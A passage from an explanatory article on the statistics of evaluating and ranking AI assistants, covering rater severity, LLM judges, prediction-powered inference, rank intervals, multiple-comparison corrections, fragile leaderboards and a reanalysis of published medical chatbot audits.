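*P*ₖ is the probability that a rater gives an answer the score *k*, and *P*ₖ₋₁ is the probability of the next lower score. *θ* is the quality of the answer, *δ* is the difficulty of the criterion, *α* is the rater's severity, and *τ*ₖ is the extra difficulty of reaching score *k*. All four are in logits, or logarithms of odds. On a pass/fail mark, if one specialist has a 75% chance of passing an answer (odds of three to one), a specialist who is one logit more severe would have a 52% chance of passing it.

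The model can separate severity from quality only if the ratings overlap. Suppose Spanish specialists rate only Spanish answers, and German specialists only German ones. If German answers score lower, they may be worse, or the German specialists may be stricter. Adding one logit to the quality of every German answer and one to the severity of every German specialist leaves all the predictions unchanged, so no analysis of these ratings can show which explanation is right. The same problem arises when one specialist rates assistants A and B and another rates C and D.

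Such an audit can still rank the systems within each country if every rater there scored all of them. To compare countries, some raters have to score answers from both countries, for example bilingual specialists who rate a shared set. The simplest way to compare systems is to give each rater all four assistants' answers to the same questions.

Riley and colleagues tested a simpler adjustment, in which they subtracted each rater's average from that rater's scores and divided the result by the rater's standard deviation. This helped most in simulated studies that distributed the translations poorly, so they recommend it only weakly. It can also do harm if raters see different systems, because a specialist who rates only the best assistant would have an adjusted average of zero, the same as one who rates only the worst.

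Neither adjustment corrects for a rater's preference for one system, because both treat each rater as equally strict with every system. An analyst can add a term for each combination of rater and system, but an audit with ten questions per rater has too little data to estimate those terms well.

### Language models as raters

A language model can rate thousands of answers for a few dollars, so a team with a small panel may want to use one as a judge. But models differ in severity far more than trained people do. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000, three times each. The average scores of the strictest and most lenient models differed by 219 points. On English essays from a second collection, the gap was 15% to 33% of the scale, compared with about 1% between two trained human raters.

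Correlations with human scores did not show these differences, because a correlation doesn't change when a rater lowers every score by the same amount. On the Brazilian essays, all 12 models had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56.

A model judge's severity can also change between versions. In all five comparisons between an older and a newer model, the average score shifted by more than chance would explain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the largest shift, scoring the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did, which is equivalent to about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. If the invented audit used the older version for A and B and the newer one for C and D, that shift would probably decide the ranking. During the study, the provider also withdrew Sunkavalli's access to one of the models.

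Sachdeva and Boudol found that, across 33 models, those with higher scores on a general intelligence index tended to need stronger evidence before they called a comment hateful. A team that upgrades to a more capable judge may therefore get a different standard as well as fewer mistakes.

Sunkavalli also found that adjusting each model's average to match human scores on 10 essays cut the typical error from 191 points to 167. Using more essays reduced it only slightly further, to 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. The remaining error was mainly disagreement about individual essays, which adjusting the average cannot remove. To detect version changes, a team can have the judge rescore a fixed set of answers from time to time. In the same study, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, but the smallest shift, of 19 points, needed about 100.

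Asking the same judge several times helps much less. In Sunkavalli's study, averaging repeated scores made them more consistent but no closer to the human scores. In Kishore's simulated example, a single rating had a reliability coefficient of 0.74, where 1 is perfect. Five ratings from the same model and prompt raised it to 0.78, while four ratings spread over two models and two prompts raised it to 0.88. The example also included a bias towards longer responses, which the reliability and agreement statistics did not reveal.

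If one version of one model rates every system, a constant difference in severity does not change the ranking. The ranking can still change if the model favours some systems. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) cites several studies in which models preferred their own answers or longer ones. Sunkavalli tested whether adjusting for severity changed which automated judges agreed best with people and found no reliable reversals, but that test ranked the judges rather than the systems they rated.

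### Correcting a model's ratings with expert ones

Dorner and colleagues show that an automated judge can agree closely with experts and still rank systems incorrectly. A judge that agrees with experts on 85% of answers could overrate one system by 15 points and underrate another by 15. Without further information, its ranking is reliable only for systems more than 30 points apart.

Statisticians can remove this bias by having experts rate a random subset of the answers. The simplest such method, prediction-powered inference, takes the judge's average over many answers and adds the average difference between expert and judge on the subset:

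corrected score = judge's average on the large set + average of (expert − judge) on the subset

The specialist passed assistant B on 30 of 40 questions, or 75%. Suppose a model judge passes 34 of the same 40 answers, or 85%, and then passes 320 of B's answers to 400 new questions, or 80%. The judge's pass rate on the original questions was ten points higher than the specialist's, so subtracting ten points from its rate on the new questions gives a corrected score of 70%.

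The correction removes the judge's average bias but adds noise, because the team has to estimate that bias from 40 answers. Suppose the judge passed six of those answers that the specialist failed, and the specialist passed two that the judge failed, so they agreed on 80%. The standard error of the corrected score is then 7.2 points. The specialist's 40 marks alone give a standard error of 6.8 points, so the extra 400 ratings have made the estimate slightly less precise.

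A weighted version avoids this problem. It starts from the expert average and moves only part of the way:

weighted score = expert average + *λ* × (judge's average on the large set − judge's average on the subset)

The best value of *λ* depends on how closely the two sets of marks are correlated. Here the best *λ* is about 0.45, which gives a score of 73% and a standard error of 6.3 points. The 400 model ratings therefore add as much information as about seven more expert marks.

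In general, the correction multiplies the effective number of expert marks by at most

1 / (1 − *ρ*²)

where *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's and the experts' marks. In the example *ρ*² is 0.16, so 40 expert marks could never be worth more than 48, however many answers the model rated. Dorner and colleagues proved that, for pass/fail marks, no unbiased method can do better than this unless it uses further information about the questions.

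They also proved that *ρ*² can't exceed one half if the judge agrees with experts no more often than the tested system succeeds. The correction can then save at most half of the expert marks. Suppose an assistant fails on 10 of 100 questions, and the judge makes ten mistakes when marking its answers. If all ten are false alarms, the judge flags 20 answers, half of which are real failures, and the saving factor is 1.8. If five are false alarms and five are missed failures, the saving factor is about 1.2.

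In experiments on two benchmarks, the factor stayed below two in nearly every case. The clearest exception was when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. The experiments used models from 2024 and earlier, but the limit depends only on how the judge compares with the system under test, so it also applies to newer models. Auditors can save more if marking is much easier than answering, for example when the judge has a detailed answer key, or if they use a strong model to judge a product built on a much weaker one.

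### How many expert ratings to keep

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses the same idea to plan an audit. A model rates all the answers, then experts rate a random sample of them. The estimate combines both sets of ratings. It remains valid even if the model predicts the experts' ratings badly, because the team knows each answer's chance of being in the expert sample.

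Let *n*\* be the number of ratings that an audit using only experts would need, *N* the number of answers that the model rates, and *R*² the estimated squared correlation between the two. Rearranging Kim's formula gives the number of expert ratings still needed as

*n* = *N*(1 − *R*²) / (*N*/*n*\* − *R*²)

For an audit that would need 200 ratings from experts alone, the results are:

| *R*² | 400 model ratings | 2,000 model ratings | Unlimited model ratings |
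|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 183 | 171 | 168 |
| 0.50 | 134 | 106 | 100 |
| 0.70 | 93 | 65 | 60 |

The minimum in the last column is *n*\*(1 − *R*²). A judge like the one in the example, with an *R*² of 0.16, would save at most 32 of 200 expert ratings. That saving may not justify the work of collecting hundreds of extra answers and checking the judge for drift.

The team has to estimate *R*² from a pilot, and this estimate is also unreliable when the pilot is small. For the 40 answers in the example, a rough 95% interval for *R*² runs from about 0.01 to 0.40, so the minimum number of expert ratings could be between about 120 and 198.

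Kim also considers sampling more heavily where the model predicts expert ratings poorly. If *R*² is 0.8 for one half of 1,000 answers and 0.3 for the other, the smallest sample that matches the precision of 200 expert ratings has 33 answers from the first half and 61 from the second. The advantage over a uniform sample is usually small. It reached 12.9% when the *R*² values were 0.8 and 0.1, but was barely 2% when they were 0.6 and 0.3.

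A comparison needs expert ratings for every system, because the automated judge may score one too high and another too low. The team can have experts rate all four assistants' answers to the same random subset of questions, then apply the correction to the differences between assistants. The relevant correlation is then between the judge's score differences and the experts', which the team has to measure separately in a pilot.

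The correction also treats the experts' ratings as the truth. If one specialist supplies all of them, that person's preferences still affect the result, and the rater-by-system variance of 0.01 does not shrink however many answers the model rates. The team should therefore divide the expert subset among several specialists, as it would in an audit without a model judge.

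## From ratings to comparisons and ranks

After the specialists finish marking, the team ranks the assistants by score. If one of A's marks changes, A's score moves by 2.5 points, but its place either stays the same or jumps. A's place also depends on the other three assistants' marks. A score can therefore be fairly precise while the place based on it is very uncertain.

Suppose A alone passed seven of the 40 questions, B alone passed four, and the two got the same mark on the other 29. If the team drew 40 new questions from a population with those proportions, B would lead about 14% of the time and the two would tie about 8% of the time. The table gives possible splits for all six pairs, with p-values from the exact McNemar test.

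| Pair | Only the first passed | Only the second passed | p-value | Chance that the order reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 7 | 4 | 0.55 | 14% |
| A and C | 9 | 4 | 0.27 | 6% |
| A and D | 11 | 3 | 0.06 | 1% |
| B and C | 7 | 5 | 0.77 | 23% |
| B and D | 9 | 4 | 0.27 | 6% |
| C and D | 8 | 5 | 0.58 | 16% |

### Rank intervals from the bootstrap

A rank interval is the range of places that the data leave possible for a system. The easiest way to get one is a bootstrap that resamples the questions:

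1. Put the marks in a table with one row per question and one column per assistant.
2. Draw 40 rows at random, returning each row before the next draw, so that some questions appear several times and others not at all. Keep each row whole, so that all four assistants still face the same questions.
3. Recalculate the scores and places, breaking ties at random.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times.
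5. For each assistant, discard the best 2.5% and worst 2.5% of its places. The places that remain are its 95% rank interval.

With the splits above, a normal approximation to this procedure gives roughly these results:

| Assistant | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78% | 18% | 4% | under 1% | 1 to 3 |
| B | 17% | 54% | 25% | 5% | 1 to 4 |
| C | 5% | 24% | 52% | 19% | 1 to 4 |
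| D | 1% | 4% | 19% | 76% | 2 to 4 |

Only about 40% of the resamples reproduce the whole published order.

If the questions come in groups, such as four about each patient, the team should draw patients instead of single questions. If several specialists rated every answer, the team can draw specialists as well as questions in step 2. Drawing both counts some residual variation more than once, which makes the intervals slightly too wide. If each specialist rated a separate set of questions, the team draws specialists together with everything they rated.

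With one specialist, every bootstrap resample draws the same person. With three, one resample in nine contains the same person three times, and the bootstrap understates the variance between raters by about a third, compared with about 8% for twelve specialists.

The bootstrap has a more serious weakness when systems are close. *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, 2020) shows that with more than two tied populations, bootstrap intervals contain the true rank less often than they should, and that coverage falls towards zero as the number of populations grows. If all four assistants were equally good, they would share first place, and D's interval of 2 to 4 would exclude its true rank. This happens because the bootstrap adds noise around the observed scores as if they were the true ones, so an assistant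 that scored low by bad luck has a low expected score in every resample.

### Overlapping intervals and six comparisons

Many readers instead check whether two systems' confidence intervals overlap. Suppose both scores have a standard error of *e*. Each 95% interval extends 1.96*e* on either side, so the intervals separate only when the scores differ by more than 3.92*e*. But the standard error of the difference between two independent scores is 1.41*e*, so a difference of 2.77*e* is enough to be significant at the 5% level. Requiring the intervals to separate is equivalent to requiring a p-value below about 0.006. The overlap rule is usually even stricter for paired results.

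In one version of its ranking, LMArena gives a model's place as one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. In the invented audit, this rule would put all four assistants joint first, because even A's Wilson interval overlaps D's. The rule gives only the best place that the intervals allow, so a reader who saw D listed as joint first wouldn't know that it could also be last.

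The opposite mistake is to test every pair at the 5% level. If four assistants were equally good, the six pairwise tests would produce at least one false positive about 20% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 / 6, or 0.0083. Holm's method is slightly more powerful. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 6, the next with 0.05 / 5, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that is above its threshold.

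A's lead over D is not significant at the first step, even with the mid-p value of 0.035. With 14 discordant items, the split would have to be 13 to 1 for the exact test to reach significance. Keeping the same power at the Bonferroni threshold takes about 54% more questions than a single comparison.

All six comparisons count, not just the three between neighbours, because the team learned which assistants were neighbours from the same data, and the published ranking also implies that A is better than C and D. Three comparisons are enough if the team named one assistant in advance, such as the one its hospital already uses, and compares only that one with the others.

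The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict than Holm's. It limits the expected share of false positives among the differences an audit reports, rather than the chance of reporting any false positives. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) applied it to a stated list of primary tests and labelled the rest exploratory. The method suits a study with many questions, but Holm's is a better choice for a short ranking, where one false positive can put the wrong product at the top.

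### Formal intervals for ranks

Mogstad and colleagues avoid the bootstrap's problem by working from differences between scores. They first build intervals for the differences that are all correct together 95% of the time. Then, for each system, they count how many others are clearly better and how many are clearly worse:

best possible place = 1 + number clearly better

worst possible place = number of systems − number clearly worse

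Their example ranks five American areas by how well children from poor families do later in life. Trenton is third. Linton is clearly better and Albany is clearly worse, but Gordon and Jordan can't be reliably distinguished from Trenton, so the interval for Trenton's rank is 2 to 4. Jordan is fourth but has a much larger standard error, and its interval is 2 to 5.

For the intervals to cover all six differences in the invented audit together, each must extend about 2.57 standard errors on either side. The largest difference, A's lead over D, is only 2.27 standard errors, so no assistant is clearly better than any other, and every rank interval is 1 to 4. The normal approximation behind these figures is rough with 40 pass/fail marks, but exact tests with Holm's correction give the same result.

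A team that cares about only one assistant's rank can use a narrower interval, because it has to cover only the differences involving that assistant. The method can also list every system that could be among the best few. *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) provides free software for all three calculations and applies it to the 2018 PISA mathematics tests of 15-year-olds in 37 countries. The United Kingdom came 13th, with an interval from 7 to 23, and 12 countries could have been in the top five. Poland and Switzerland scored 515.6 and 515.3, with standard errors of 2.6 and 2.9. Each score was precise, but the two were too close to tell which country was ahead. The ranks at the bottom of the table were much clearer, and Colombia was almost certainly last.

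The method also works when a model does most of the judging. *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues, 2024) uses prediction-powered inference to combine a few human comparisons with many by a model, then counts clear wins and losses in the same way. In its tests on 12 language models, intervals based only on a model's judgements often did not match human preferences.

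### What hospital and school league tables showed

Statisticians had this argument about ranking public services in the 1990s. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996), in *League Tables and Their Limitations*, argued that sampling uncertainty limits how precisely anyone can compare schools or hospitals. They noted that the media immediately ranked institutions and examined the apparent best and worst. Adjusting for pupils' earlier attainment or patients' illnesses made comparisons fairer, but the adjusted tables kept many of the raw tables' faults.

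Later studies also cast doubt on rankings of institutions. Marshall and Spiegelhalter's *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics* called institutional ranks "extremely unreliable" summaries of performance and warned that small institutions could receive unjustified blame or credit. *Annual league tables of mortality in neonatal intensive care units* found that the ranks of nine units fluctuated substantially over six years. According to Public Finance, Leckie and Goldstein found that only a handful of English schools were distinguishable from average.

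Hospitals treat different patients, but auditors can give every AI assistant the same questions, so they don't need to adjust for difficulty. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter also warn that the order of schools can depend on their intake, because one school may do better with weak pupils and another with strong ones. The order in an audit can likewise depend on the mix of questions.

Goldstein and Spiegelhalter recommend multilevel models, which treat institutions as broadly similar unless the data show otherwise and pull extreme scores towards the average. A winner's lead is usually partly luck. In the invented audit, sampling error accounts for about half the variance between the four scores, so a rough adjustment would move A from 82.5% to about 77% and D from 62.5% to about 68%, reducing the gap from 20 points to about nine. Four scores are too few to estimate the adjustment well.

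*Performance league tables* recommends control charts for units within one system, such as the National Health Service. A control chart shows the average with limits for ordinary chance variation and singles out only the units outside those limits. The audit's average is 72.5%, with limits of three standard errors at 51% and 94%, and all four assistants fall between them. However, the article describes league tables as useful for comparing different systems, and AI assistants are competing products, so people will still want to know which is better.

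### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model estimates the effects of systems, questions and raters together. For pass/fail marks it can take the form

log( *P* / (1 − *P*) ) = system + item + rater + (item × system) + (rater × system)

where *P* is the probability that a rater passes a particular system's answer to a particular item. The system terms are fixed effects, because the team wants an estimate for each named assistant. The others are random effects, and the model estimates the variance of each. Unlike a simple average, it can handle an audit in which some raters missed some answers.

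The simplest mixed-effects model has one random effect for each group, called a random intercept. Defence testers use it to allow for good and bad days, as Mobility Engineering's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* explains. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), which tested whether AI explanations help people make decisions, used a random intercept for each case, with a different type of model for ratings from 1 to 5.

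An intercept for each item accounts for its difficulty, but if three raters mark every answer, the model also needs an item-by-system term. Without that term, the model would treat 120 marks on 40 answers as evidence from 120 answers, and its intervals would be too narrow.

A dozen raters are often too few to estimate the rater variance terms precisely. A 95% interval for a variance estimated from twelve values runs from half the estimate to nearly three times it. The rater-by-system variance is even harder to estimate if each specialist rates only ten questions. With the variance components from the earlier example, about a quarter of such audits would estimate it as zero, even though its true value is above zero.

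Twelve raters still average out most individual preferences, but they are too few for conclusions that depend on the size of the rater variance or for comparing groups such as hospital and community pharmacists. In those cases, a simpler analysis works better. The team averages the difference between A's and B's scores for each specialist, then builds an interval from the twelve averages. With so few values, the interval should extend 2.20 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96.

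NIST AI 800-3, the 2026 report by Keller and colleagues, recommends that evaluators choose an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions, and presents mixed models as one promising option. NIST tested mixed models on results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. For generalized accuracy, they gave similar scores to simple averages, with narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on further assumptions about the data, which are hard to test with only four assistants and 40 questions. The benchmarks had answer keys, so the results don't show how many human raters a mixed model needs.

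The statistical models can also help decide what data to collect next. The language models averaged about 83% on two tasks, one about tables of penguins and one about logical fallacies. Their answers to the same question were more consistent on the penguin task than on the fallacy task, but their performance varied more between questions. More questions would therefore be especially useful for the penguin task, while repeated runs would help more with the fallacy task.

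### Resolution diagnostics

Kotawala proposes publishing a resolution ratio for each pair, which is the number of questions in the test divided by the number needed to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power. A pair is unresolved if the ratio is below one. For A and D in the invented audit, the ratio is about 0.66, and the team would need about 61 questions to detect the gap. For A and B, the ratio is 0.11, and they would need about 375.

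He compared five small open models on four tests from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which gave 40 pairs. Eleven pairs were unresolved, including all seven with gaps of two points or less, and none of the eleven had a gap above five points. Correcting for 40 comparisons raised the number of unresolved pairs to 14.

Allowing for similarities among questions on the same subject raised the number of unresolved gaps between neighbouring ranks on MMLU-Pro from four of nine to six. Fourth and fifth place were 6.6 points apart, a difference that would take only 432 questions to detect without this correction. Because the difference came mainly from a few subjects, the correction raised the requirement to 13,621 questions, more than the test contains. A gap of five points is therefore not a safe threshold in general.

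A gap can be statistically significant and still be "unresolved". To reach a ratio of one, a gap has to be at least 2.8 standard errors, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.005. One pair had a gap of 0.46 points and a p-value of 0.049 on the standard test, but the benchmark had only about half the questions that the ratio requires. Kotawala also calculates the ratio from the observed gap, which is uncertain. The ratio is a good guide to how large the next audit should be, but it adds no evidence about which system is better.

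### Removing a handful of votes

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested how few votes they could remove from a preference leaderboard to change its top model. On Chatbot Arena, removing two of 57,477 votes was enough.

The leaderboard uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a strength *θ* and sets the probability that system *i* beats system *j* at

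1 / (1 + e^−(*θᵢ* − *θⱼ*))

Under this formula, a model is very unlikely to lose to a much weaker opponent, so such a loss lowers its estimated strength more than a loss to an equal. In the two votes, the second-placed version of GPT-4 lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th, and removing those votes put it first. Tamara Broderick, one of the researchers, said the voters may have clicked by mistake or not been paying attention (The Decoder, *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*).

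The researchers searched for the most damaging votes to remove and found that removing two was enough to displace the top model. When they removed 1% of the votes at random, the top model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. In a direct contest between two models with 57,477 votes, erasing a lead of two standard errors would take about 480 removals. The much smaller number needed here suggests that the top two models were practically tied.

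MT-Bench, where experts judged the answers, was much more robust. Changing its top model required removing 92 of 3,355 judgements, or 2.7%. Huang and colleagues suggest that expert raters and carefully written questions may explain this. But MT-Bench was also fairly robust with an AI judge, where changing the top model required removing 40 of 2,400 judgements. It also had only six models, with fewer close rivals at the top, so the size of the gap between the top models may matter more than the raters' expertise.

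A small audit can run the same check by hand. Removing four questions that only A passed would put B first. Those questions are 10% of the audit, compared with 0.003% for Chatbot Arena, but the percentage is larger only because the audit is so small, so it doesn't show that the ranking is more robust. The team should publish the number of marks whose removal would change the leader and recheck those four answers, because a single marking error among them would matter.

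### Composite scores and "any serious problem" rules

A composite score combines several criteria, usually as a weighted average. Suppose the specialists also score how well each assistant supports its claims with sources, and give A 60, B 72, C 76 and D 58. The order then depends on the weight for accuracy:

| Weight on accuracy | A | B | C | D | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 66.8 | 72.9 | 74.2 | 59.4 | C, B, A, D |
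| 50% | 71.3 | 73.5 | 73.0 | 60.3 | B, C, A, D |
| 70% | 75.8 | 74.1 | 71.8 | 61.2 | A, B, C, D |

C ranks first if accuracy gets less than 44% of the weight, B if accuracy gets between 44% and 62%, and A if accuracy gets more than 62%. D ranks last whatever the weights because it scores lowest on both criteria.

A criterion's stated weight can also differ from its actual effect on the ranking. If every assistant scores between 90 and 92 for clarity, clarity will hardly affect the order even if it carries half the weight. Rescaling each criterion to have the same spread fixes this but makes each result depend on which products entered. Average win rates also depend on the entrants. Huang and colleagues cite work showing that a developer could raise a model's rank by entering many slightly weaker near-copies for it to beat.

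Some auditors instead fail an answer if it has a serious problem on any criterion. This makes sense when one fault makes an answer unsafe, since clear writing can't compensate for a dangerous dose. But the failure rate then depends on how the problems are spread across answers. If A and B each have 12 serious problems in 40 answers, but A's are in 12 different answers and B's are in five, A's failure rate is 30% and B's is 12.5%.

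Marking errors also add up under this rule. If a rater wrongly flags a sound answer 4% of the time on each of five independent criteria, 18% of sound answers will fail. A vague criterion that raters disagree on can therefore determine the ranking, even if the other four are reliable.

To test whether the weights determine the order, the team can:

- fix the main weights or rule before seeing any scores
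- recalculate the ranking with equal weights, and again with each criterion left out
- draw several thousand sets of weights from the range that specialists consider reasonable, with a fresh bootstrap sample of questions each time
- publish the score for each criterion and any weight at which first place changes hands

Varying the weights and the questions together matters because a lead may survive either change alone but not both. Even NIST, which used a composite index called CoRIx in its pilot evaluation ARIA 0.1, left the weighting of indicators and the uncertainty of the combined score for later work.

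### When to publish tiers instead of places

Systems can be grouped into tiers when every system in the upper group is clearly better than every system in the lower one, after correction for all the comparisons. Suppose the four assistants had passed 34, 33, 22 and 21 of the 40 questions, and the assistants with 33 and 22 passes had split their discordant questions 13 to 2. That 11-question lead would be about 3.2 standard errors, enough to separate two tiers, but the order within each tier would remain unknown.

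More questions don't always produce tiers. If the team had asked 160 questions and found the original percentages and the same rates of disagreement, A would be clearly better than C and D, and B clearly better than D. The rank intervals would be 1 to 2 for A, 1 to 3 for B, 2 to 4 for C and 3 to 4 for D. The systems still couldn't be split into tiers, because A and B, B and C, and C and D would all be too close to separate. Placing A and B in one tier and C and D in another, for example, would imply that B is better than C, which the data wouldn't show. The team should publish the rank intervals and the three clear differences instead of tiers.

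Users who only need a product that is good enough may prefer tiers based on a fixed standard. Suppose a clinic decided before the audit that an assistant must give acceptable answers to at least 60% of such questions. With a correction for testing four assistants, the Wilson interval for A starts at about 63%, so A meets the standard. The intervals for B, C and D all include 60%, so the audit can't establish whether they meet it.

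## Medical audits and whether their rankings hold

Medical audits of chatbots usually resemble the invented audit. Clinicians collect a few dozen questions that patients ask about one condition, put them to three to five chatbots, and have two or three specialists score the answers on a numerical scale or a standard questionnaire. *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots* used 44 parents' questions about vitamin D deficiency, and describes an earlier audit of advice on rickets that had 22 questions, three models and two specialists. Some audits use more questions, such as the 108 about heart failure in *Comparative quality, readability, and factual reliability of four publicly accessible chatbot systems* (Qin, Shao and colleagues, 2026).

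Many of these papers rank one chatbot first, but which one varies by specialty. Gemini came first and ChatGPT last in *Identification of quality and safety concerns in AI chatbot responses*, an audit of advice on sedation. ChatGPT beat Gemini in *Comparative evaluation of ChatGPT and gemini responses to patient-oriented questions*, which covered breast cancer. In *Applicability of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Chatbots in Medical Physics*, DeepSeek came first and Gemini last.

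Chance in the choice of questions can't explain all of the disagreement between the three rankings, because Gemini's lead over ChatGPT on sedation was very large and steady, at 1.8 to 1.9 points in each of the four groups of questions. The audits also differed in their raters, dates and product versions, any of which could reverse a ranking. Someone who wants advice on a fourth condition can't tell which ranking to follow.

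Which chatbot ranks first can also depend on the measure. *The readability and quality paradox* describes a study of 28 questions about children's health. Grok scored highest on DISCERN, a questionnaire for judging written health information, while Gemini scored highest for quality and DeepSeek was the most readable. In *Quality and Readability of Four AI Chatbots Answering Search-Derived Patient Questions*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn that differences in such scores don't establish that one chatbot is more accurate or clinically better than another. DISCERN suited their own audit poorly because most of the questions weren't about treatment.

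### The five-chatbot audit

In June 2026 the Irish Times published a column by Houston (2026), *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?*, with a summary stating that a fifth of answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek were "highly problematic". The figure comes from *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation*, which Nicholas Tiller and six colleagues published in BMJ Open that April, using answers they had collected in February 2025.

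Each chatbot got 50 questions, ten each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Half were closed, often with one correct answer, and half were open, usually calling for a list. *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* (Hedrih, 2026) quotes "Does 5G cause cancer?" and "Which supplements are best for overall health?" The questions were adversarial, designed to push chatbots towards misinformation.

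Two experts in each field rated the answers as non-problematic, somewhat problematic or highly problematic, using criteria set in advance. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, an answer was problematic if it could plausibly lead a lay person to ineffective treatment or harm when followed without professional guidance. Of the 250 answers, 49 were highly problematic and 75 somewhat problematic.

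ScienceAlert gives the share of problematic answers, counting both grades, for the three worst chatbots: 58% for Grok, 52% for ChatGPT and 50% for Meta AI. Together they gave 80 problematic answers, which leaves 44 for DeepSeek and Gemini. Gemini had the most non-problematic answers of the five, so the split between those two can vary only slightly.

| Chatbot | Problematic answers out of 50 | Share | Wilson interval |
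|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 29 | 58% | 44% to 71% |
| ChatGPT | 26 | 52% | 39% to 65% |
| Meta AI | 25 | 50% | 37% to 63% |
| DeepSeek | 23 to 25 | 46% to 50% | 33% to 63% |
| Gemini | 19 to 21 | 38% to 42% | 26% to 56% |

In the last two rows, the interval covers every count in the range. All five intervals include the overall average of 49.6%, and Tiller and colleagues found no significant difference in quality among the chatbots (p = 0.566).

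A paired test of Grok against Gemini would be more sensitive, but it probably still wouldn't support the ranking. Their totals differed by eight to ten answers. With ten possible pairs, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.005. Even a ten-answer difference would meet that threshold on the exact McNemar test only if Gemini had no problematic answer on any question that Grok answered well.

Grok stood out on one measure, giving more highly problematic answers than a random distribution would predict (z = 2.07, p = 0.038). Ticong (2026) made this the headline of *Grok Had Highest Share of ‘Highly Problematic’ Health Answers in BMJ Open*. BMJ Group's press release put the number at 29 of 50, but 29 is Grok's total for both grades of problem. A z-score of 2.07 corresponds to 15 highly problematic answers, or 30%, with an interval from 19% to 44%. The other four chatbots averaged 17%. If all five were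 equally likely to give such answers, at least one would still stand out this much about 18% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that Grok was worse, though it may well have been.

These intervals leave out the uncertainty from disagreements between the experts. The paper's abstract and the press release include no agreement statistic and no rule for settling disagreements. If the two experts agreed on 85% of answers, they would have disagreed on seven or eight for each chatbot, which is nearly the gap between Grok and Gemini. Settling those disagreements differently could have changed the ranking.

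### Which of its differences survive

The type of question made a clear difference. Of the 125 answers to open questions, 40 were highly problematic, compared with nine of the 125 answers to closed questions, a gap of about 25 percentage points. The answers to open questions came from only 25 questions, and the five chatbots may fail the same ones. But even if all five always got the same mark on each question, the 95% interval for the gap would still exclude zero, running from about 4 to 46 points. The format may explain part of the gap, since a list of ten supplements has more places for an error than a yes or no answer.

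The difference in disclaimers between Gemini and ChatGPT also holds up. Ticong reports that 44 of Gemini's 50 answers advised seeing a health professional or carried a similar disclaimer, compared with 28 of ChatGPT's. The exact paired p-value can't be higher than 0.004, no matter how the two sets of answers overlapped, so the difference meets the significance threshold for ten pairwise comparisons. But a disclaimer doesn't make an answer accurate. Grok used more disclaimers than ChatGPT and had more problematic answers. BMJ Group's release also describes the answers as having "few caveats or disclaimers", which seems inconsistent with Ticong's total of 179 disclaimers in 250 answers.

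The differences between topics are harder to interpret. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition. Carsten Eickhoff, a professor of medical data science who wrote the ScienceAlert article, attributes this to the larger and better organised research on vaccines and cancer. That is plausible, but different experts rated each topic, and stricter nutrition experts would have produced the same pattern.

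Every product in the table has since changed. Hedrih lists the versions in the five-chatbot audit as Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 for Meta AI, Grok 2 and ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT 3.5 is surprising, because *Comparing five generative AI chatbots’ answers to LLM-generated clinical questions* used the most current free versions in early 2025 and listed GPT-4o for ChatGPT. Either the audit Hedrih lists versions for used an older model than most users had, or its label is wrong.

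The audit's ranking is out of date. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, and by 2026 *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses* was testing GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, while other auditors were testing Grok 4.1.

### Audits with more questions or a fuller design

A larger audit can separate some products. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* put 150 patients' questions about respiratory illness to three current chatbots, hid the products' names from the raters and repeated the questions to measure consistency. These are the results of the first round:

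| Chatbot | Clinically acceptable | 95% interval | Major safety errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 132 of 150 (88.0%) | 81.8% to 92.3% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 122 of 150 (81.3%) | 74.3% to 86.8% | 9 |
| Grok 4.1 | 111 of 150 (74.0%) | 66.4% to 80.4% | 15 |

The study compared the three chatbots with Cochran's Q, which extends McNemar's test to more than two systems, and got 22.07 (p < 0.001). With these totals, a Q of 22.07 means that the three chatbots' marks differed on only 30 of the 150 questions. ChatGPT's 21-answer lead over Grok is therefore significant however those 30 questions were split. In the least favourable case, ChatGPT would be right and Grok wrong on 25 questions, and the reverse on 4, which gives a p-value of about 0.0001.

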